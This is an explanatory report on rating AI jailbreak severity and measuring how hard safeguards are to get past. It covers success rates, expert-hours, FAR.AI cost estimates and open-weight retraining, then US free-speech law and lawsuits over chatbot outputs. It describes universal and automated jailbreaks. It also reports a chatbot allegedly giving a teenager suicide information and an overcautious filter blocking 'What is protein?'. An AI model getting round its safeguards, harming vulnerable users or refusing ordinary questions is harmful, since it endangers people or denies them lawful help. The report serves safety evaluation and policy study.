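- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
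- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work gets 0.

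The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The Amazon findings would presumably be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account of them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company's own examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a textbook database attack found in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

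Output quality also affects the score. If a technique produces many supposed flaws and only a few are real, the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick them out, so the capability gain is lower. The score therefore reflects something like the jailbreak tax.

Anthropic illustrates the changing baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The model's output is the same in both cases, so nobody can assign a severity from the output alone.

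Adding up the scores might rank a widely known technique with a modest capability gain above a hard-to-find one that gives experts a major advantage. The draft partly addresses this problem by treating the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in common software or if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but may not lower it.

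The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in late 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents strikingly similar, though Tom's Hardware, which published the article, couldn't confirm that Anthropic had shaped the later one. The documents differ mainly in how they combine scores and what the top score means.

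| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Combining the scores | Add all four, then raise the level if judgment requires it | Score severity and likelihood, then add them, with capability gain setting both a lower and an upper limit |
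| Highest capability gain | Output at expert level, or a major acceleration of experts' work | Attacks about as capable as those of the same kind of model without safeguards |
| No capability gain | Informational | Left to ordinary security practice and the platform's policies |

The Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3. Its upper limit keeps a well-known and easily used jailbreak from getting a high rating if it adds little to what attackers already have. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a jailbroken model that only does the same scores zero for capability gain. It could score higher if it produced a better attack than the ones for sale.

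The other ratings are more concrete than in Anthropic's description. A technique gets the top score on scope only if it works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without being redesigned. It gets the top score on deployment only if a novice can use it with little effort to carry out a largely automated attack. It scores zero on discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure.

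The framework is not yet a settled standard. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and accept comments until December 21, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Both scales also cover only cybersecurity. A version for biology would need to establish what people can already do with textbooks, search engines and other models, and the laboratory trial shows that even a rough answer takes a lot of work.

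Recovered output is "very similar" to what was withheld if it lets an attacker do about as much as the same model without safeguards would. This gives the term a fairly exact meaning, but usually only a closed model's developer and the testers it chooses can run the unprotected version, so outsiders can't independently check the comparison.

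## How much effort it takes to get past current safeguards

If a jailbreak can recover most of what an unprotected model would write, much of the remaining protection comes from how hard the jailbreak is to find. Developers and researchers often measure this difficulty by the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts (or of harmful requests) that lead to an answer a grader judges harmful. A single rate means little by itself because it depends on the requests, the number of attempts, the grader and whether the filters were on.

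### One jailbreak, three success rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document for a family of models released in July, shows how much the filters matter. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using a set of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was under 1%. The jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks with the safeguards OpenAI had at the time, and on none after OpenAI added more.

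The 83% figure is for the model alone, while the 0% figure is for a finished product facing an attack that its developer had already studied. An attacker with a new technique would presumably do better than 0%, but none of these figures shows how much better.

The choice of requests can change the rate even more. OpenAI took a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last reply for each, and estimated that 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the same model failed to refuse 41% of the prompts in OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks. The two rates are for different harms, but they also come from different kinds of requests. Few ordinary users want harassing text, whereas every prompt in the jailbreak collection is an attempt to get something forbidden.

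A fixed collection of prompts also tends to favour the newest model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test in which other models wrote the prompts to defeat GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older ones to score badly. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it hadn't used in training. This is a sensible precaution, but the test can't measure how well Astra will resist attacks that people invent once they can practise on it.

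MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, is trying to make such rates comparable. Its method assigns each attack to exactly one category based on how it works, so that testers can show which kinds they covered. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers use the same criteria to measure a system's safety before and during an attack. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 5% of plain requests and 25% of disguised ones. The disguise then accounts for 20 percentage points, which the 25% rate alone would not show.

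MLCommons also recommends checking the grader separately for each kind of attack, because a good average can hide one kind that the grader consistently misjudges. However, the method covers only single messages to a system with no memory of earlier ones, so it leaves out people who work up to a request over a long conversation.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Someone whose attempt fails can usually try again. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

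$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, as mentioned earlier, and a 99% chance in 459. If the developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about 4,600 attempts to reach 99%. That would be tedious by hand but is easy to automate. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes government testers in London whose software sent a chatbot thousands of prompts before the chatbot supplied instructions for a biological weapon.

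Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports a much larger count by the same institute. Across 22 models, 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. At that rate, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average combines strong and weak models, and skilled and clumsy attacks, so it may not reflect any particular attacker's odds.

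Real attempts aren't independent either. Suppose the average is 1% because one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. Sending a randomly chosen request 100 times then has the same 1% chance of success as sending it once. An attacker can also have a higher chance of success than the formula gives, by studying each refusal and adjusting the next prompt so that the chance rises with every attempt.

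Developers can make each attempt less likely to get past the safeguards as a user keeps trying. OpenAI refuses requests more readily from accounts it assesses as higher risk. If the chance of success per attempt dropped from 1% to 0.1% after the first ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 17% instead of 63%.

Account bans force a persistent attacker to keep opening new accounts. This is more likely to deter attackers if each account requires a verified identity rather than just a free email address. OpenAI says that accounts crossing its risk thresholds may face closer review, tighter blocking or a ban, and that the thresholds vary between products. Outsiders don't know how soon a ban usually comes, so they can't calculate how many accounts an attacker would need.

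Needing many exchanges can also work against the attacker. OpenAI points out that a serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. If each one needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would rarely get through them all, as with the ten-step project in the discussion of filters. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the same technique keeps working, so the most careful evaluations concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

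The Astra card also reports results by number of attempts. In one test, attacking models converse with Astra and adapt to its replies. Astra passes at $n$ attempts only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. This is closer to what a determined attacker faces than an average over single prompts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors, but it ran the test without filters, so the result covers only the model itself.

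### Hours of expert work

Another way to measure this effort is to time specialists as they try to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems, published such figures in December 2025. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

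UK AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of one, using a technique that was already public. The other took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

The comparison covers only two unnamed systems, which may come from different companies, so it doesn't establish a trend. The institute also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers were correct or that a novice could use them. And the hours measure the work of discovering a jailbreak, which only the first person has to do. The 10-minute result was quick because someone else had already found and published the technique. If the 7-hour jailbreak became public, the next attacker might also need only minutes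 to use it, until the developer fixed it.

In 2026, AISI's testers still got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newer models, at least for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Indian Express says the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This was probably the same test.

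AISI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards between rounds. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

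This account comes from OpenAI. As of 26 October 2026, UK AISI's own blog had no post on GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. The finding is fairly credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses, but the account may leave out details that would embarrass OpenAI further.

Unlike an ordinary attacker, AISI's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, saw the filters' results immediately and could read the reasoning of the model that checks for dangerous content. An outsider of equal skill would probably need longer to get past the safeguards. Four private companies had similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

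Less public detail is available about the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondhand account, says that CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, for security flaws. It credits AISI with more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or better filters. It doesn't give the hours spent or success rates for either body. CAISI is much smaller, with about $10 million in funding for 2026, while AISI has £360 million of government backing.

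### What a jailbreak costs to find

The number of hours an attack takes depends on the expert, so FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, estimated costs in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of running the same software against four leading models. The software combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into new attacks. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts against each model, according to the accompanying press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyberattacks.

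| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

Skill made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from under 2% to 46%. The formula for repeated attempts does not account for this, because it treats the hundredth attempt as no better informed than the first.

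The figures for the two stronger models are lower limits that depend on how long FAR.AI searched. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, in which case a few hundred more attacks might have included a success. FAR.AI also held some attacks back and describes the leaderboard as a floor. The dollar amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which someone starting from nothing would first have to build.

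FAR.AI is only partly independent of the industry. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that FAR.AI, where Gleave is chief executive, tests models before release for many developers, but they don't name them. Any developers that had already fixed problems FAR.AI reported might do better on its leaderboard than against an unfamiliar tester.

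FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found one in every round. The results are compatible because FAR.AI automated combinations of known techniques, while AISI's specialists had inside information and could invent new techniques. The model seems to be well protected against attacks that take little effort but still vulnerable to those that take more. A buyer who read only FAR.AI's leaderboard or only AISI's findings could be misled about how strong the safeguards are.

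AISI attributes the differences in resistance between companies' models mostly to how much effort the companies put into building and testing their defences. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

Companies also differ in how they respond to warnings. Barton-Cooper reports that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for such findings, but participants usually sign agreements not to disclose them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this hides the extent of the problem, so a company with few published jailbreaks may just have more people bound by these agreements.

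### Which harms have become harder to reach

Safeguards against biological weapons have improved the most. In AISI's comparison, which concerned biology, the time needed to get past safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Anthropic's own tests of Constitutional Classifiers, described earlier, also support this, but AISI's comparison is stronger evidence because the institute doesn't sell the products it tests.

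There has been much less improvement in cybersecurity. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on a chatbot that was probably GPT-5.5, and often only hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the two, OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards so that they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity. The reports are too vague to rule out some increase in effort, but the hours needed clearly didn't rise anywhere near tenfold.

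OpenAI's filters also catch a larger share of high-risk material in biology than in cyber. On test sets of deliberately difficult examples, they detected 94.8% of the high-risk biological material and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material, so the miss rate was nearly four times as high for cyber. The cyber set may be harder, but the result fits AISI's finding that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology.

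AISI suggests that misuse is easier to defend against when the information involved has few legitimate uses. Blocking detailed questions about growing a dangerous virus inconveniences a small number of researchers, whereas blocking every search for software flaws gets in the way of the people who fix them. Developers may build a filter for one kind of harm and rely on little more than refusal training for others. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests even without a jailbreak.

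Automation could reverse some of the progress. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace expert hours with computing time, expert hours will become a poorer measure of security. Developers will then need to know how much computing an attack takes and whether they would notice the attack.

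AISI has broken every system whose safeguards it has tested, so no developer can honestly promise that its model will never give a forbidden answer. But some models are harder to break than others. In FAR.AI's test, two of the four models resisted a broad set of public techniques that broke the other two for less than $300. FAR.AI therefore argues for a minimum standard made up of attacks that some developers' models already withstand. This standard is far short of perfection, but products from two of the largest companies in the field would still have failed it in July 2026.

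### Models that anyone can download

All four models on the leaderboard are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can train away the refusals and leave the filters off instead of searching for a clever prompt. AISI found that attacks on these open-weight models took about as little time as attacks on the most poorly defended hosted models.

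The developer of a hosted model can block a newly discovered jailbreak for every user at once, but a fix to an open model reaches only people who choose to install it. People can also retrain their copies of an open model, so the success rate of jailbreak prompts is a poor measure of how hard its safeguards are to get past. Even if no prompt worked, a single round of retraining could remove the safeguards.

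The main alternative is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. AISI reported early evidence in 2025 that this could keep a model from learning harmful skills without damaging useful ones. In October 2026 it published a test on open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but the protection didn't necessarily survive further training, so an attacker who has the removed data may be able to restore the harmful skills.

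Open models are usually less capable than hosted ones, which limits the harm for a while. AISI found in mid-2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open model, also trailed the leading American hosted models.

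Strong safeguards on a hosted model can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, even if they can't stop it. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can repair software or prepare in other ways before the ability becomes cheap and widely available. Based on the recent lag, the buffer for cyberattacks may last only 4 to 7 months, or less if someone shares a jailbreak for the hosted model before then.

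## The buffer-zone argument and free speech law

British government testers have got past the safeguards of every system they have tested, so a model that refuses the worst requests before its release may still answer them afterwards. Salib would therefore attach legal consequences to some milder outputs too, and he calls this extra regulated content a buffer zone. In the United States, such a rule would almost certainly be challenged in court, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to regulate speech.

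### From jailbreaks to rat poison

Salib wants the law to judge outputs because nobody can write a rule that guarantees safe weights. But tests before a release can miss a lot, because a regulator's testers have limited time, while millions of people can try prompts afterwards. Users of GPT-4, for example, soon found ways around its safety training.

A rule that covers only instructions for the nerve agent VX might therefore take effect only once a dangerous model is in public use. Salib concludes that the law should also respond when a model gives instructions for tear gas or rat poison. Both are far less dangerous than VX, but he treats such an output as a sign that someone could easily jailbreak the model into giving instructions for something worse.

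Salib considers consequences ranging from a payment for each mildly dangerous output to a ban on release, or even an order to destroy the model. He doesn't think payments are enough for the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage of a pandemic, and a company that can't pay has too little reason to be careful.

The harsher the sanction, the more reliable a warning sign the milder output has to be. Weak evidence could justify an order for more tests, but a regulator would need much stronger evidence to order a developer to destroy its model.

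### Narrow tailoring

A law that permits instructions for bubble bath but forbids instructions for poison distinguishes them by content. If a model's outputs are protected speech, a court would normally apply strict scrutiny to such a law. The government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts little speech beyond what that interest requires. Salib thinks a rule against VX instructions alone might pass. A buffer zone is harder to defend because it deliberately restricts less dangerous material too.

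He cites *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) as a warning. A federal law had made it a crime for commercial websites to post sexual material harmful to minors unless they restricted access by age. The Supreme Court kept the law on hold because the government hadn't shown that filtering software on home computers, which restricts adults less, would be less effective than the law.

*Ashcroft* was more about alternatives to restricting speech than about margins of error, so Salib is right to say only that it suggests a buffer zone might fail. Under its reasoning, a court would ask why the regulator can't test directly for the most dangerous outputs in a secure setting, as the British testers do. The government could answer that no test covers everything millions of users will try, but it would then have to show that penalizing rat-poison instructions makes up for what the tests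 miss.

*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) is probably a bigger obstacle. The government defended a ban on images that appeared to show child abuse but involved no real child, partly by arguing that the ban would help it suppress images of real abuse. The Court refused to let the government ban lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech. The argument for a buffer zone relies on much the same reasoning as the government's.

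In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court narrowed the reach of its 2004 decision in *Ashcroft*. Texas had required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court upheld the law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test. It reasoned that the law in *Ashcroft* was a ban that also kept material from adults, whereas the Texas law only required adults to prove their age.

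This supports the buffer-zone argument very little, because a penalty on the answer itself is closer to a ban than to an age check. It might support a law that required users to prove their identity before a chatbot discussed toxic chemicals in detail. Even that comparison is loose, because the Texas case involved material that minors have no constitutional right to access, while most information about rat poison is lawful for everyone.

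Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison explain in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that if a model's outputs were protected speech, a ban on releasing it without a licence could also count as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, but they sometimes apply a milder test when a rule targets what software does instead of what it expresses. One appeals court did so in 2000 for limits on exporting encryption code.

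### Intent and imminence

Strict scrutiny might not be the right test for speech that could lead to violence. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish such speech only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. This test fits a speaker urging on an angry crowd much better than it fits a language model.

Suppose a tester gets instructions for a nerve agent from a model three months before its planned release. The developer didn't intend this output and had trained the model to refuse. It is unclear what it would mean for the model to intend harm. An attack isn't imminent either, since only the tester has the instructions. The output would fail both the intent and imminence parts of the *Brandenburg* test, although it is just what a safety law should catch. Salib therefore thinks *Brandenburg* could be even harder to satisfy than strict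 scrutiny.

Other exceptions to free speech protection would still apply. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output is probably protected much as human writing is, but remains subject to existing exceptions such as defamation. Tone (2026) notes in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that a court let a claim proceed against the publisher of a detailed manual for contract killers, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to a crime. These exceptions could cover a chatbot that coaches someone through an attack, but are unlikely to cover rat-poison instructions that a tester obtains in an office.

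### Whose speech it would be

Salib avoids this problem by arguing that outputs are no one's protected speech. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate their makers' ideas. Developers, by contrast, build chatbots to produce text on almost any subject, including subjects the developers know nothing about and opinions they would reject. Users usually ask a question because they want something they haven't already thought of, so the answer isn't their speech either. The model has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights come from the rights of the people behind it, so it can't claim a right that none of them has.

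This would still leave outputs with some protection. Salib proposes that courts treat them either as the speech of someone without First Amendment rights, which Americans may still want to hear, or as tools that people use to produce their own speech.

Salib relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) for the first option. The government refused to let a Belgian Marxist into the country, and American professors who wanted to hear him objected. The Supreme Court accepted a "legitimate and bona fide" reason for the refusal, a much lower standard than strict scrutiny. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the case depended on the government's special powers over immigration. Salib replies with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the Court gave much stronger protection to a union organizer who was already in the United States and so had speech rights of his own.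 He also cites a 1974 decision that let prisons refuse journalists' requests to interview particular inmates.

For the second option, Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld limits on where adult cinemas could operate. The rule referred to the content of films, but its purpose was to prevent crime. He acknowledges that the evidence linking the cinemas to crime was weak.

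| How a court might classify outputs | What the government would have to show | Likely prospects of a buffer zone |
|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring | Poor |
| Tools for producing speech | A substantial interest, moderate tailoring, and other ways to communicate | Uncertain |
| Speech by someone without speech rights | A legitimate and genuine reason | Good |
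| Not speech | Little or nothing under the First Amendment | Best |

The second row is uncertain partly because Salib himself says that, to pass that test, regulators should target material help in making especially dangerous compounds rather than forbid chemistry in general. Rat poison is hardly one of those compounds by his standards. A law also fails the test if a substantial part of its burden on speech does nothing for its goal, so a buffer zone would pass only if penalizing the milder outputs made the dangerous ones less likely to reach the public.

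### The case for protecting outputs

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). In the introduction, they say they are inclined to think the First Amendment protects AI output. They give some weight to the rights of a model's creators but more to those of its users, who want to read the outputs and use them in their own speech.

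In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Henderson supports the point about readers with *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down restrictions on receiving communist propaganda by mail from abroad. The foreign senders had no First Amendment rights to assert, so the case seems to show that readers can have strong rights of their own.

Salib answers that *Lamont* was mainly about the government making people identify themselves as dissidents. The decision gives some support to each side. The Court ruled for the mail's intended recipients, which favours Henderson, but on the narrow ground that they had to request it in writing. It didn't decide what the government could do to the material itself.

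Salib uses imprecise control twice, first to justify a buffer zone and then to argue that outputs don't express the developer's ideas. The second argument is strong for a VX recipe that the developer tried hard to withhold, but weaker for a general account of a dangerous subject that the developer deliberately trained the model to give, as OpenAI does with safe completions. Many outputs in the buffer zone could be of this kind, so the developer's claim that outputs express its ideas may be strongest for the additional outputs Salib wants the law to cover.

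Atkinson and colleagues go further than Salib, arguing that a model has no intention to communicate, so its output isn't speech and users have at most a weak right to receive it. They limit the argument to general-purpose models and accept that some protection may apply when a developer directs a model to produce a particular output. They think a trivial filter wouldn't be enough, because developers could then turn any output into protected speech with almost no effort.

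The dispute is still open. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law* (2026), law professor Evelyn Aswad calls it a lively debate and looks to international law on free expression.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the question while deciding whether *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* could go ahead, but declined to settle it. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son used it for months and then took his own life. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a right to receive what its chatbots write.

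Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't sell to. But the company still had to show that its chatbots' output was speech. It had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media without explaining how they were alike in the ways that matter for free speech.

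Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice if a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output resembled that situation and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

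She didn't hold that the output wasn't speech, and she didn't choose a test for rules about outputs. Her reasoning also differs from Salib's, because she treated the users' rights as depending on whether the output was speech, while Salib is willing to call it speech and deny only that the speaker has rights. Barrett's opinion also gives only limited support, since she wrote only for herself, raised questions without answering them and was discussing the removal of other people's posts.

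The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that the case moved on to the exchange of evidence and that the defendants could renew their motion within 90 days. FIRE, a free speech advocacy group, supported an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong to rely on Barrett, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* page calls Conway's analysis cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also criticizes the ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses the ruling's words "at this stage", which left room for a different answer later.

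The parties settled before the court gave that answer. A trial court's order doesn't bind other courts, so the next judge can decide the issue afresh. That will probably happen soon, since a tracker cited by Tone lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

### Whether a mild output predicts a dangerous one

Under any test that looks at tailoring, the buffer-zone argument depends on the factual claim that a model that explains rat poison is more likely than other models to explain VX after a jailbreak. Salib supports this claim by pointing out that users have jailbroken released systems. Those jailbreaks show that safeguards fail, but not that a model's milder outputs can be used to predict which safeguards will fail.

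There is reason to expect some connection, because refusals on different subjects seem to share a weak point and a universal jailbreak bypasses many of them at once. But the developer may have chosen to allow one answer and block the other, or the model may have no usable information about nerve agents.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30 of 100 models could easily be jailbroken into giving working instructions for a nerve agent. The value of a warning sign depends on how often it also appears in the other 70.

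| Warning sign | Models with it among the 30 | Models with it among the 70 | Share of models with the sign that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains rat poison when asked, and every developer allows this | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Explains rat poison when asked, but some developers try to prevent this | 27 | 35 | 44% |
| Refuses at first, then explains rat poison after a jailbreak | 24 | 7 | 77% |

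In the first row, the sign gives the regulator no new information. The last row is the most informative because the model gave an answer its developer had tried to prevent. A rule based on failed safeguards would therefore probably predict danger better than one based on the answer's subject.

Two teams of researchers could test the buffer-zone argument experimentally. One team would spend a fixed amount of time trying to get milder outputs from many models. The other, without knowing the first team's results, would try to get dangerous outputs in a secure setting, and experts would check whether the instructions were correct. The argument would have good support if the first team's results predicted the second team's across different developers and kinds of safeguard.

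The second team would have to record how long each success took, because if skilled testers can eventually break every model, all 100 belong in the dangerous group and no warning sign can distinguish them. A more useful finding would be that models that explain rat poison after ten minutes of testers' effort also explain VX after far fewer hours than the rest. FAR.AI's cost estimates suggest that models differ enough for such a comparison, but the estimates cover only four models.

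Penalizing certain outputs could also make them less useful as a warning sign of more dangerous ones. If the law named rat poison, developers would block answers about it, perhaps with a crude filter, and their models would pass a test on rat poison without becoming any safer on nerve agents. A regulator inspecting models could reduce this problem by keeping its test subjects secret and changing them often. A rule that penalizes developers for each forbidden output can't keep its subjects secret, because developers have to know what it forbids.

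### The cost in lawful answers

Most people who ask about rat poison want to get rid of rats or help a dog that has eaten the bait. A rule against instructions for making the poison wouldn't forbid answering them. But the developer has to enforce the rule with training and filters that make mistakes, and it would be liable for letting the forbidden instructions through but not for blocking permitted answers.

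Suppose a developer earns one cent from an answer and owes $1,000 for each answer the rule forbids. Blocking a request then saves money whenever the chance of a forbidden answer is above 1 in 100,000. A developer that wants to keep its customers would be less strict, but the rule would still give it a reason to block many harmless requests for every harmful one.

Tone, who works for FIRE, expects broad liability for harmful advice to have this effect. A developer can't check every output the way a newspaper can check every sentence before publishing, so it might block whole subjects. One of his examples of useful information at risk is advice on choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom, which is very close to the question about the kitchen sink. Tone is making a prediction on behalf of an advocacy group, but Anthropic's voluntary safety margin on Claude Fable 5 initially blocked the question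 "What is protein?", so a wide margin can block a lot of ordinary information. The First Amendment stops the government from imposing such a margin, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing one.

American free speech law already has safety margins, but they usually favour the speaker. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court protected some false statements about public officials because fear of damages would otherwise discourage true ones. A buffer zone does the reverse by penalizing some harmless outputs to ensure that harmful ones are caught. A court that treats outputs as protected speech would need strong evidence before accepting a buffer zone.

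A regulator could avoid much of this problem by using milder outputs only to decide which models to test further. If inspectors got past a model's refusal to explain rat poison, they could spend another week trying to get instructions for a nerve agent, and delay the release only if they succeeded. Developers would owe nothing for the milder answer, so they would have less reason to withhold it from the public. This approach would also fit *Ashcroft* better than a penalty would, though a court that treated outputs as protected speech might still object to any delay before release.

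## Lawsuits over outputs obtained by getting past safeguards

An injured person can sue under existing negligence, product liability and copyright law, without waiting for a legislature to pass a new law. Developers often respond that the prompt was to blame. The strength of that defence depends on whether the prompt came from the person who was harmed, someone who went on to harm others, or a claimant looking for evidence.

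### When the user is the person harmed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, gave him information about ways to end his life and drew him away from his family. Their seven claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

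The parents call the death the "predictable result of deliberate design choices." They point to GPT-4o's memory, which stored personal details, and its tendency to agree with the user. They allege that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release the model sooner. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages. If so, this failure differs from most jailbreaks because the system detected the danger but let the conversation continue.

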